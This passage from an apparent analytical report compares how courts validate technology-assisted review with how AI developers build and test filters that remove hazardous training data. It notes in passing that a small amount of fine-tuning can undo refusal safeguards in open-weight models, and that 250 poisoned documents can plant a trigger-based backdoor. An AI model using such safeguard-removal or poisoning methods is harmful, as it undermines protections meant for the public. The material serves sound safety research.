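The plaintiffs in *Insulin Pricing* modelled their 10% stopping rule on one from *In re Uber Technologies*, the lawsuits brought by passengers who say that Uber drivers sexually assaulted them. The court in that case required sampling beyond the null set, so that validation would also cover documents that people had read and rejected.

*FTC v. Uber* is a separate lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency. By mid-2026 Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents from employees' files, which it said was a quarter of the total. The FTC calculated that the total would be only about 72,000, which it called shockingly low. Uber replied that its estimate had left out messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would probably be about 156,000. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents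 Granted by Court*, the FTC asked Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% and to order a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive.

On 2 July Hixson refused the first request because Uber had only 11 days left to finish. He granted the second and ordered Uber to hand over 300 non-privileged documents from the first training set. Reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that reviewers were interpreting its requests too narrowly. Hixson saw no way to settle the disagreement without looking at some of the documents.

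Uber argued that its training decisions were work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a case and can usually keep private. Hixson answered that if irrelevant training documents revealed the lawyers' thinking, so would the responsive ones, and no review could produce any documents. He also pointed out that the court in *Winfield*, a case Uber had cited, had ordered a sample of the same size.

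The sample was the more useful of the two requests because recall is measured against the reviewers' own judgment of what is responsive. If they recognised only half of the documents the FTC was entitled to, a model that learned from them and reached 75% recall by their standard would find about 37.5% of those documents. Raising the target to 85% would increase this only to 42.5%.

A sample of 300 is small, but it can detect an error of that size. If reviewers mark 10% of the training documents responsive and miss another 10%, about 11% of those they mark non-responsive are responsive, so the sample would contain about 33 of them. If the FTC found none, the rule of three would put the share at no more than 1%. The reviewers would then have recognised at least about 92% of the responsive training documents, assuming the ones they marked responsive were correct. The sample would not show whether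 the model then found similar documents elsewhere.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

Two days before Hixson's order, another judge in the same federal district refused in *Schulte* to make LinkedIn disclose its test results. LinkedIn had used 25 search terms to narrow its collection, then used Relativity's aiR, the generative AI tool in the Redgrave study, to decide which of the remaining documents were responsive. People checked samples of aiR's decisions. The court applied the principles it would have applied to TAR and created no special rules for generative AI, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026).

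The plaintiffs objected to applying search terms before the AI tool because documents without those terms would never reach it, but they did not argue that the terms were too narrow. The court allowed the terms, noting that LinkedIn would otherwise have to process several terabytes of documents. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the court might have taken the objection more seriously if the plaintiffs had challenged the terms themselves.

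The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. The court held that LinkedIn had disclosed enough under the parties' interim protocol by explaining how it checked samples, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. WilmerHale advises parties that want these figures to write the requirement into the protocol before discovery begins.

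*Schulte* and *FTC v. Uber* are compatible, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the protocol and the requesting party's grounds for objecting. In *Schulte*, the court considered the protocol satisfied, and the LinkedIn plaintiffs offered only speculation that something was wrong. In *FTC v. Uber*, the FTC had a low production figure and a specific disagreement about how reviewers were interpreting its requests.

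The ruling is weaker authority for replacing human reviewers with AI. As Berman and colleagues note, neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether LinkedIn could do this, so the court did not decide the issue. They also identify two disclosure questions that the ruling left open. One is whether a party must reveal its prompts, the written instructions for what the tool should look for. Lawyers can usually keep their instructions to human reviewers private, but a prompt also serves the same purpose as training documents in older forms of TAR, and a narrow one could exclude responsive documents throughout the collection. The other is whether an opponent can see the tool's written reasons for each decision, including the arguments it generates against its own conclusion. Those reasons, which no lawyer writes, would be useful for finding mistakes.

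### How a party could game its own test

Guha and colleagues use a patent case between Qualcomm and Broadcom to explain how a dishonest party could exploit its control over TAR. Qualcomm had denied taking part in an industry group called the Joint Video Team, because participation would have waived its patent rights. At trial, Broadcom discovered that Qualcomm had not handed over 21 emails from the group's mailing list. Qualcomm had not used TAR, but Guha and colleagues consider how it could have used TAR to hide the emails.

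A single recall figure for all documents can hide low recall for one type. Suppose that the responsive documents are 800 technical reports and 200 emails, and the software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, which many opponents would accept, but it is 87.5% for reports and only 25% for emails. If one model searches for both 100,000 documents about patents and the 21 emails, it can miss every email and still have 99.98% recall. An elusion test would probably not reveal this, because a random sample is unlikely to include any of the 21.

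Epic Games raised a similar complaint against Apple. It said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. If Apple had found all of those but only 57% of the other responsive documents, its overall recall would have been

3.8 million / (2.2 million + 1.6 million / 0.57) = 76%.

The dispute arose even though the parties had agreed to exclude from the calculation any group of duplicates or automatic documents that made up more than 2% of the total.

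A party could also mistrain the model. If Qualcomm's irrelevant training examples included many emails from other mailing lists, the model might learn that mailing list emails were irrelevant. In a small simulation by Guha and colleagues, a model started with one JVT email chain and had to find the notes of a JVT meeting among 1,329 irrelevant messages. The model misclassified the notes with high confidence until about the 400th round of labelling, so a party that stopped earlier would have missed them. Guha and colleagues used a very simple model and the older kind of active learning, and they acknowledge that other systems may behave differently. Continuous active learning is harder to mistrain because it depends less on the first examples and because people read the documents before producing them.

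Other methods affect what the software can read. Poor scanning can turn "JVT" into "IUT". Software that keeps only the 20,000 most common words may discard "JVT" as an unknown word. Limiting the vocabulary is a normal design choice, so an opponent who discovered it would have great difficulty proving it was deliberate.

The simplest way to raise reported recall is to judge the test sample strictly. In Francis's example, recall was 58%, but if the reviewer of the elusion sample had dismissed two-thirds of its responsive documents as marginal, the party would have reported 81%.

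Different safeguards address these methods:

| Way to distort the result | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Judge documents from the null set more strictly | A blind reviewer reads samples from all groups mixed together |
| Interpret the requests narrowly throughout | The opponent reads a sample of documents marked non-responsive |
| Hide poor results for one category | Report recall separately for each category or request |
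| Inflate recall with near-identical documents | Remove duplicates and large groups of automatic documents |
| Make documents unreadable to the software | Disclose how it processes text, or let an independent expert inspect it |

*Peanut Farmers*, an antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, combined some of these measures. The court's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) required a lawyer who knew the case to do a blind review of 300 accepted documents mixed with up to 2,500 rejected ones. The producing party had to hand over any documents in the sample that were responsive and not privileged but that it had missed. The order applied equally to TAR and manual review, consistent with Peck's warning against holding TAR to a higher standard.

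Neither this order nor the *Broiler Chicken* protocol fully protects against a producing party that interprets the requests narrowly. The blind reviewer works for that party and may share its interpretation, and the opponent never sees the documents the reviewer marks non-responsive. The samples in *Winfield*, *Valsartan* and *FTC v. Uber* address this by letting the opponent see some of those documents, as does the Justice Department's practice of reading the sample itself.

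Reporting recall separately for each category is the best way to reveal low recall that an overall figure hides, but it can require a lot of reading. To estimate recall to within five percentage points in each of ten categories, a party would need a sample containing about 3,850 relevant documents. Guha and colleagues concede that this may be impractical when relevant documents are rare. No sample could usefully measure recall for a group as small as the 21 emails. A targeted search for "JVT" would take far less work, but the opponent would have to know to ask for it.

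Companies that are often sued have a further advantage because they can test software on documents from earlier cases and learn what it tends to miss. Guha and colleagues propose public test collections so that the companies' opponents can do the same. They conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, because courts can already punish deliberate tampering and opponents can find missing evidence by questioning witnesses. But they have no data on how often parties game TAR, and the threat of punishment does little to deter methods that look like ordinary technical decisions.

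### The argument over transparency

Requesting parties argue that they need details of the process because the producing party is searching on their behalf for evidence that may damage its own case. The producing party controls the training, the stopping point and the test, and most mistakes favour it. Requiring requesting parties to show a deficiency first is also partly circular, because the figures they are asking for are often the best evidence of a deficiency. In *Schulte*, LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting the results would have required little extra work.

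Producing parties answer that disclosure leads to further disputes that can cost more than TAR saves. Guha and colleagues quote two lawyers, Christine Payne and Michelle Six, who complain that opponents have "weaponized" the demand for transparency. Disclosing irrelevant documents may reveal embarrassing information or help the opponent with a different lawsuit. Parties that search by keyword or by hand have rarely had to show an opponent what they rejected, so stricter rules for TAR could push parties back to these less effective methods. An opponent with a say in the training documents could also try to bias the model towards marking too many documents as relevant.

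Both sides have a point, but the objections are stronger for some disclosures than others. Sharing every training document is expensive and, with continuous active learning, reveals little about the final result. Grossman and Cormack argue that sharing them gives requesting parties false comfort. Guha and colleagues also reject the practice and would rather producing parties publish better measurements, such as recall for each type of document. But if the producing party makes all the relevance judgments, measurements alone can't show whether it interpreted the requests too narrowly.

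Parties can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on disclosure before they start. In July 2026 the two sides in an antitrust case against the healthcare payments company Zelis and several insurers asked a court to approve the protocol attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). They had settled their disagreements about whether to allow the older form of TAR, how to check the search terms and how to validate the results. A party that trains its model once must reach at least 70% recall and 60% precision. A party that uses continuous active learning can't stop until the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, contain no more than 10% to 15% responsive documents. It must then promptly give its opponent the responsive documents from the last two batches, so the opponent can judge whether the review is still finding anything important. Validation uses samples of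 accepted, rejected and unread documents.

If the parties can't agree on what to disclose, a sensible minimum is to show the opponent a small random sample of the documents marked non-responsive. Reading 300 would take about 12 hours at the speed of the reviewers in *Lawson*. The producing party can remove privileged documents first and require the opponent to return or destroy the rest, as Rio Tinto and Vale did. Courts could order the same sample after a keyword or manual review, so a party couldn't escape this disclosure by avoiding TAR.

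## How hazard filters are built and checked today

An AI developer that filters hazardous text out of its training data has even more control over the process than a litigant using TAR. The developer defines what counts as hazardous and trains and tests the filter, and no opponent can ask a judge for a sample of what the filter let through. Much of the public evidence about these filters therefore comes from a few research teams that chose to publish their methods.

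*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a hazard filter. It studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with a small amount of further training. The team wanted to know whether a model that had never been trained on the dangerous material would be harder to misuse.

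They worked with the topics covered by WMDP-Bio rather than with real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons, such as virology and genetic engineering. Its developers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology. In the account of this filter below, "hazardous" documents are those that cover the WMDP-Bio topics, although most are harmless in themselves.

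### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

The filter works in two stages, a cheap keyword check followed by a classifier:

1. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178.
2. Software searches every training document for these terms. A document that contains fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data.
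3. A classifier scores the remaining documents from 0 to 1. It reads long documents in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above a cut-off.

The team trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model.

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents used in the main part of training and 9.36% of the about 89 million used in a shorter final stage, which had more scientific text. The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage, so the two steps together removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged.

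O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's cut-off at 0.0105 because that removed about 5% of the final-stage documents, and they did little further tuning. A cut-off of 0.5 would have removed only 2.02%. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, but they did not set a recall target. When Cochrane's team built its classifier for randomised trials, it had instead fixed recall at 99% and accepted whatever amount of reading that left.

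### What the 98% recall figure covers

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist has 98% recall. Their labelled test set contains 30,330 documents from three sources:

| Source | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Basis for the label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Texts supplied with the WMDP tests | 2,444 | 7,483 | Experts' selection |
| The same kind of text, rewritten by a model as lectures, exams or articles | 7,338 | 5,401 | Label of the original |
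| Web documents | 1,027 | 6,637 | Llama 3.3 70B |

The blocklist had 98.0% recall and 58% precision on the first two sources. When the web documents were included, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44%.

The test is narrower than it looks because Llama labelled only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. This part of the test therefore could not include any documents that the blocklist had missed. The published percentages support this. They imply that the blocklist flagged about 16,450 documents from the first two sources and 24,120 from all three, and the difference of about 7,660 is almost exactly the number of web documents in the test.

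The 98% figure is therefore good evidence only about scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The test papers did not supply the blocklist terms, but they came from the same collection as the papers that did and probably share much of their vocabulary. Somebody describing a laboratory technique on a web forum might use everyday words and none of the 6,178 terms. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study missed many documents because the documents used different words from their search terms.

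The recall figure also covers only the first stage, the blocklist. The team describes the classifier's training and cut-off but doesn't report its recall. If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier wrongly clears a tenth of those, end-to-end recall is about 88%.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well either stage worked on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the filter had removed. These included virology papers, but also a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The team concluded that the filter probably removes many harmless documents, but they could not tell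 from these examples what it had missed.

The retained collection is large enough for rare misses to matter. About 375 million documents passed the blocklist in the main part of training. If one in 10,000 were hazardous, 37,500 hazardous documents would remain, more than the 24,453 papers supplied with WMDP-Bio.

### Judging the filter by the model

O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filter's recall must be high enough because the filtered models do much worse on tests of the hazardous topics. They did not measure recall on the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them in two ways. They had the model pick from four listed answers, and they also presented each answer separately to see which one the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

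| Training data | Hazardous topics, four options shown | Hazardous topics, options scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist throughout, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version of the test and lost little or no general ability. They also resisted later training on the hazardous material, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They could still use hazardous information included in the prompt.

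This is strong evidence that the filter worked as intended, and in some respects it is more useful than a recall figure. Recall counts every document equally, while testing the model shows whether it learned anything from the documents that got through. The two filtered models scored almost the same on the hazardous topics, although one trained on millions of documents that the classifier had cleared. Those documents probably contained little of what the test measures.

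The comparison can't show which documents the blocklist missed, because both models trained on them. The test's developers also wrote some of the questions from the same collection of papers that supplied the blocklist, so the filter should be especially good at removing the answers. Related knowledge that the questions don't cover could remain in the model without affecting its score.

Tests of this kind can also be flawed. Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP-Bio question gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could all answer 405 of the items correctly without seeing the question, and they excluded those items from the multiple-choice results above. A developer using the original test would therefore measure test-taking skill as well as knowledge of biology.

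A developer can estimate a filter's recall before training a model, but can test the model itself only after paying to train it. If the model shows too much hazardous knowledge, the developer may have to filter the data again and retrain. Trial runs with small models help, but a larger model may learn more from the same few missed documents.

### Filters tested on medical text

Two later studies used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because small models learn enough medicine for researchers to measure the effect of removing it. The first, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual tokens as well as whole documents.

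Recall measured by document can overlook a lot of relevant text. Rathi and Radford estimated that about 77% of the documents in their training collection contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier marked only 18% as medical. Most of the documents it kept must therefore have contained at least a little medical text. None of that text counts as a miss if the classifier was right that each document was mainly about something else. Models can still learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short passages in English documents.

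In the largest models tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens reduced the ability to predict medical text far more than removing documents did. The model trained after document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute, while the one trained after token filtering only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000.

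The filter learned from labels that other software had produced. Rathi and Radford looked inside a language model for patterns of activity associated with medical content, used those patterns to label tokens, and trained a smaller classifier on the result. They set its cut-off to give the highest F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The classifier's F1 score was 0.894 on a test set from the training collection. That score is a poor guide to how much the filter misses, because recall could be anywhere from 81% (if precision is perfect) to 100%. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although a developer worried about weapons would presumably accept wrongly removing many documents to avoid missing a dangerous one.

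Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling mistakes by randomly reversing some of the classifier's decisions before training the models. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering considerably less effective. They could compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its cut-off, so that it removed more medical text and more of everything else, but this reduced the models' general performance. The experiment is valuable because it connects the quality of a filter to its effect on a model. However, it used random errors, and a real filter is likely to make systematic ones. If a filter misses one topic completely, the model can learn that topic in full, rather than getting the scattered fragments left by a filter that misses 5% of the text on every topic.

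In *DETER*, the second medical study, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the most informative recall figure of the three. They drew 50,000 documents at random from their training collection, had the language model Qwen label each one five times, and used the majority label. They trained a classifier on some of these documents and tested it on others. Because the sample was random, it included both documents the filter would keep and documents it would remove, and there was no earlier keyword stage that could have excluded any.

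At the cut-off with the highest F1 score, the filter would have missed 15% of the medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi considered that too many, so they removed the highest-scoring documents until these made up 20% of all the text. This raised recall to 99% and lowered precision to 45%. For every 100 medical documents in the collection, the two cut-offs would remove roughly:

| Cut-off | Medical documents removed | Other documents removed |
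|---|---:|---:|
| Highest F1 score | 85 | 33 |
| Chosen for high recall | 99 | 121 |

Catching the last 14 medical documents therefore means also removing 88 others, or about six for each one caught. In a lawsuit, somebody might have to read those 88 documents. A developer filtering training data only loses some useful text, so very high recall is a much more practical target.

The 99% figure still depends on Qwen's labels. Glarou and Jaggi compared these with their own labels for 300 documents and found an F1 score of 0.89. If Qwen and the classifier both miss the same kind of medical document, measured recall will be too high.

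Random sampling also worked well because medical text is common. The figures imply that roughly 9% of the documents were medical, assuming the ones the filter removed were of average length. A sample of 50,000 would then contain about 4,500 medical documents. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous, the same sample would contain about five hazardous documents.

Despite the filter's high recall, the largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of training on medical papers to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. *DETER*'s main proposal is to use some of the removed documents during training to push the model away from medical knowledge, which raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million. This result is hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models were larger and were tested on questions about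 specialised facts.

Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, so they can't say how much of this quick recovery was due to documents the classifier missed. They also point out that the classifier sorted some of the documents they used to evaluate the models, so the evaluation could share the classifier's errors. They also used outside medical texts and exam questions, which partly addresses this problem.

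The three filters compare as follows:

| | Biology filter (*Deep Ignorance*) | Medical token filter | Medical document filter (*DETER*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the cut-off | About 5% of final-stage documents removed | Highest F1 score | 20% of text removed, for high recall |
| Reported performance | 98% recall, blocklist only | F1 score of 0.894 | 99% recall, 45% precision |
| Test sample | Papers, rewritten papers and web documents already flagged | Tokens from the training collection | Random documents from the training collection |
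| Source of labels | Experts and Llama | Patterns inside a language model | Qwen, checked on 300 documents |
| Could the test reveal missed web text? | No | Yes | Yes |

### What developers disclose

Anthropic tested filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a reduction of that size, because the advantage over guessing shrinks by a third, from 30 points to 20.

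On the same scale, the two *Deep Ignorance* filters reduced multiple-choice performance by 42% and 50%. This doesn't show that these filters had higher recall, because the tests, models and definitions of harmful text all differed. A percentage reduction in a test score also can't be converted into a percentage of hazardous documents found.

When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public record on released models in 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much was removed or how they evaluated the result. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a developer measured recall, who labelled the documents or whether anyone sampled the documents the filter kept.

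Publishing a model's test scores would only partly fill this gap. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from its training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls only from 90% to 80%. The filter may have missed much of the material, or it may have removed nearly all of it and the model may have worked out how to attack systems from its general knowledge of programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, and much of hacking probably doesn't depend on such facts. A recall estimate would help distinguish the two explanations. If recall was 60%, the developer could try a better filter, but if it was 99%, further filtering would probably achieve little and the developer would need other safeguards.

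Developers also publish figures on how often a finished model refuses dangerous requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These percentages resemble recall and specificity, but they describe the model's answers rather than its training data. A model can refuse to explain something it knows. This matters especially for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, had been enough to defeat earlier safeguards of this kind.

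Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A complete list of the topics a filter misses could help someone looking for dangerous knowledge in the model, and publishing the removed documents would collect hazardous material in one place. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed documents as a precaution, even though the subject matter was fairly harmless. They still published their code, the share of documents removed at each stage, the make-up of the test set and the blocklist's error rates. Larger developers could likewise publish an overall recall estimate and the size and source of the sample behind it, since a reader couldn't learn how to make a weapon from any of these.

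## Applying the protocols to a hazard filter

A developer could estimate its filter's recall on real training data with a stratified sample like the one in *Broiler Chicken*. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to measure recall there because the labelling would have been too difficult, and an invented example gives an idea of how difficult. Suppose that a developer starts with 400 million documents. Keywords flag 20 million of them, and a classifier removes 2 million of those. The other 398 million become training data. Experts then read a random sample from each of three groups:

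| Group | Documents | Sample | Hazardous in sample | Estimated hazardous in group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 2 million | 2,000 | 400 | 400,000 |
| Flagged but kept | 18 million | 2,000 | 4 | 36,000 |
| Never flagged | 380 million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The filter removed an estimated 400,000 of 436,000 hazardous documents, a recall of about 92%. This is effectively the classifier's recall among documents the keywords flagged, because the sample from the largest group contained nothing hazardous. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of that group, or 114,000 documents, could be hazardous. At that limit, recall would be 400,000 / 550,000, or about 73%. If the sample had contained one hazardous document, it would have represented 38,000 in the group and lowered the estimate to 84%.

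The estimate for the middle group is uncertain too, because each of the four hazardous documents in its sample represents 9,000 documents. The exact 95% interval for the group's share of hazardous documents is about 0.05% to 0.51%, or 10,000 to 92,000 documents. If the never-flagged group contained no hazardous documents, recall would be between 81% and 98%. If both groups were at their upper limits, recall would be 66%. Allowing for chance in the first sample as well, the developer could be at least 90% confident that recall was above 64%.

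### The price of a better estimate

To reduce the upper limit for the never-flagged group from 114,000 documents to 10,000, the experts would have to read about 114,000 documents from that group and find nothing hazardous. If the estimate for the middle group is right, recall would then be about 90% at that limit. The reading would take 950 hours at 30 seconds per document, the speed of an experienced reviewer screening medical abstracts, or about 4,400 hours at the speed of the contract reviewers in *Lawson*. Assuming an expert costs $150 an hour, it would cost $140,000 to $660,000, compared with $18,000 to $81,000 for reading the original 14,000 documents. The lower figures are more realistic for the never-flagged group, since most of it would be ordinary web pages that an expert can dismiss quickly. Even the higher figures are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so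 expense is a weaker objection here than in an ordinary lawsuit.

The developer could also remove all 20 million flagged documents. Estimated recall would rise to 100%, but its lower limit would be only 79%, because there would be as much uncertainty about the never-flagged group as before.

Online platforms have a similar problem when they estimate how much of their content breaks the rules. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) notes that expert labels are very good but that collecting tens of thousands per category would be much more expensive, so its method uses a language model's labels after checking the model against experts. A developer could have a language model label the 114,000 documents and ask experts to check the ones it marks as hazardous. The experts would also need to test how often the model misses hazards, particularly if it helped to build the filter, since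 it might miss the same ones the filter does.

Another method is to sample suspicious items more often. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a risk score determines each item's chance of selection but never its label. The estimate stays unbiased because each finding counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being drawn:

estimated total = (1/*n*) × Σ (*y* / *p*)

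Here *n* is the number of draws, *y* is 1 for a hazardous document and 0 for any other, and *p* is the document's chance of selection on each draw.

Sampling the never-flagged documents with the highest scores is a good way to find mistakes. Suppose 3,000 hazardous documents are among the 3.8 million highest-scoring ones. A sample of 5,000 from those 3.8 million would contain about four, while an ordinary sample of 10,000 from the whole group would probably contain none. But this method doesn't reduce the number of readings needed to rule out hazardous documents with low scores. If the developer spent half of its 10,000 readings on the high-scoring documents, only 5,000 would be left for the other 376 million, and the upper limit on hazardous documents among them would be about 226,000, twice as high as before.

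Any of these samples can give a wrong estimate if the experts mark harmless documents as hazardous. Suppose they do this for 0.1% of harmless documents. They would wrongly mark about ten in the never-flagged sample, representing 380,000 documents, and about two in the middle sample, representing another 18,000. These errors would lower estimated recall from 92% to 48%. A second expert could correct most of them in under half an hour by rereading the dozen documents.

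Hazards that the experts overlook are harder to notice, because an inattentive expert would also find nothing in 10,000 documents. The developer could test for this by mixing in known hazardous documents, including some written in everyday language. If the experts missed a fifth of those, the upper limit for the never-flagged group would rise from 114,000 to about 142,500.

### What transfers

Six practices from law and medicine would be useful for a hazard filter. No published study has applied all six to a hazard filter, so the division of work below is inferred from how courts and reviewers use them, and the costs are rough estimates based on the invented example.

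| Practice | Who would do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified samples | The developer's data team draws them and experts read them | $18,000 to $81,000 for 14,000 documents |
| End-to-end recall | The data team tracks what each stage removes, passes or adds | Engineering time, and $140,000 to $660,000 for a larger never-flagged sample |
| Blind expert labels | Experts who did not build the filter, with a second expert rechecking the documents they mark hazardous | $500 to $2,300 for about 400 more readings |
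| Inspection of missed documents | The same experts, with the data team searching for similar documents | A few days' work |
| Target and test fixed in advance | Senior managers, before filtering starts | Little, unless the filter fails and needs new samples |
| Disclosure to an outside party | A government institute or independent auditor | $2,500 to $11,500 to reread 2,000 documents, plus secure access |

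An estimate of end-to-end recall has to include the documents that the keyword stage never flagged, because they enter the training data without further checks. In *Broiler Chicken*, Gilbert also required parties to disclose files they could not process, such as encrypted ones. A developer could similarly report text its keyword filter can't check properly, such as documents in other languages.

Documents added after filtering can also bring hazardous material into the training data. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed in the final stage of training with others that the keywords had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. If the developer in the example replaced its 2 million removed documents with extra copies of documents from the middle group, it would add about 4,000 hazardous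 copies to the training data.

Mixing the samples would keep the experts blind less effectively than it does in a lawsuit. About 10,000 of the 14,000 documents would be ordinary web pages, and the experts could often guess which of the others had contained flagged words. Mixing would still hide whether the classifier had removed or kept a flagged document, the decision on which an expert is most likely to defer to the software.

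The developer should read the four missed documents carefully, because each represents thousands of others. If all four were news reports that mention a laboratory method in passing, the 36,000 documents they represent might be fairly harmless. If two of them were detailed protocols, the developer should search for similar ones and probably lower the classifier's cut-off. The developer would then need new samples to estimate recall again, because it would have used the old ones to tune the filter.

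The example filter's estimated recall meets a 90% target but its lower limit does not, so the developer has to decide in advance which of them must reach the target. To show 90% recall, the experts would have to read about 135,000 never-flagged documents without finding a hazard, even if the middle group contained exactly 36,000 hazardous documents. A developer that chose its target after seeing these results would be tempted to require only that the estimate reach 90%.

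An outside party should draw its own sample, so that the developer can't prepare for it. The sample would also need to be larger than the 300 documents that courts ordered in *Winfield* and *FTC v. Uber*. A sample of 300 from the middle group would have a 55% chance of containing nothing hazardous, while a sample of 2,000 would have a 2% chance. The UK AI Security Institute could probably do this work, since its staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*.

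### Where the analogy fails

Prevalence is much lower in training data than in legal discovery or systematic reviews. About 3.3% of the documents in *Lawson* were responsive, and medical searches often return about one relevant record in a hundred. In the example, about one document in 900 is hazardous, and among the never-flagged documents the rate is below one in 3,000. The methods are still valid at these rates, but every estimate requires reviewing more documents.

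The lack of an opponent is a more serious problem. Lawson and the FTC had a reason to question a low recall figure and a court that could order more documents. The people whom a misused model might harm don't know that the filter missed anything, and nobody represents them when the developer chooses a target. Outsiders usually can't rerun a filter the way researchers can rerun a published medical search, because they have neither the training data nor the classifier. An outside auditor would need a law, a contract or a voluntary agreement to get the access that a litigant gets from a judge.

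Mistakes are also harder to correct. A litigant that finds a missing document can hand it over the next day, but a developer that finds a missed hazard after training has to retrain the model or try to remove the knowledge. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) compared removing a skill with withholding it in small chess-playing models. Removal was a poor substitute, since models that had never been trained to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

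Stopping rules have a smaller role here, because a filter runs once over the whole collection and nobody reads most of the documents. Experts can still use them to decide when to stop labelling training examples for the classifier, and auditors can use them to make an audit more efficient. An auditor could draw random documents from the original 400 million until 50 of them were hazardous, then check how many of the 50 the filter had removed. Under Lewis and colleagues' rule, 45 or more would show at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. The auditor would need to draw about 46,000 documents at the example's prevalence. A filter with 92% recall would pass this test about three times in four.

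Proportionality also supports a much higher recall target for a filter than for a lawsuit. If the developer removed the whole middle group, it would lose about 500 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one it caught. In a lawsuit, reading 500 documents at the rates in *Lawson* would cost about $1,050, which few judges would consider proportionate for one more relevant document. The developer would lose only 4.5% of its training documents, a smaller share than O'Brien and colleagues removed with little harm to general ability.

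### How much the surviving documents can teach

The parties to a lawsuit can usually settle it with a few documents missing, but a model might learn a hazard from the few documents that a filter misses. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that language models learned some facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 training documents, although one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned. In a test with invented facts and small models, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off at about 1,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, regardless of how much clean text they trained on, though learning to respond to a trigger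 is different from learning a fact.

Facts also recur across documents, which has opposite effects in the two settings. A litigant that finds one copy of an email can miss the other nine without losing any evidence. A filter that removes nine of the ten leaves one for the model to learn from. Suppose that 5,000 documents describe a hazardous technique. If the filter misses documents at random, the number that remain depends on its recall:

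- 75% recall leaves 1,250.
- 92% recall leaves 400.
- 99% recall leaves 50.
- 99.9% recall leaves five.

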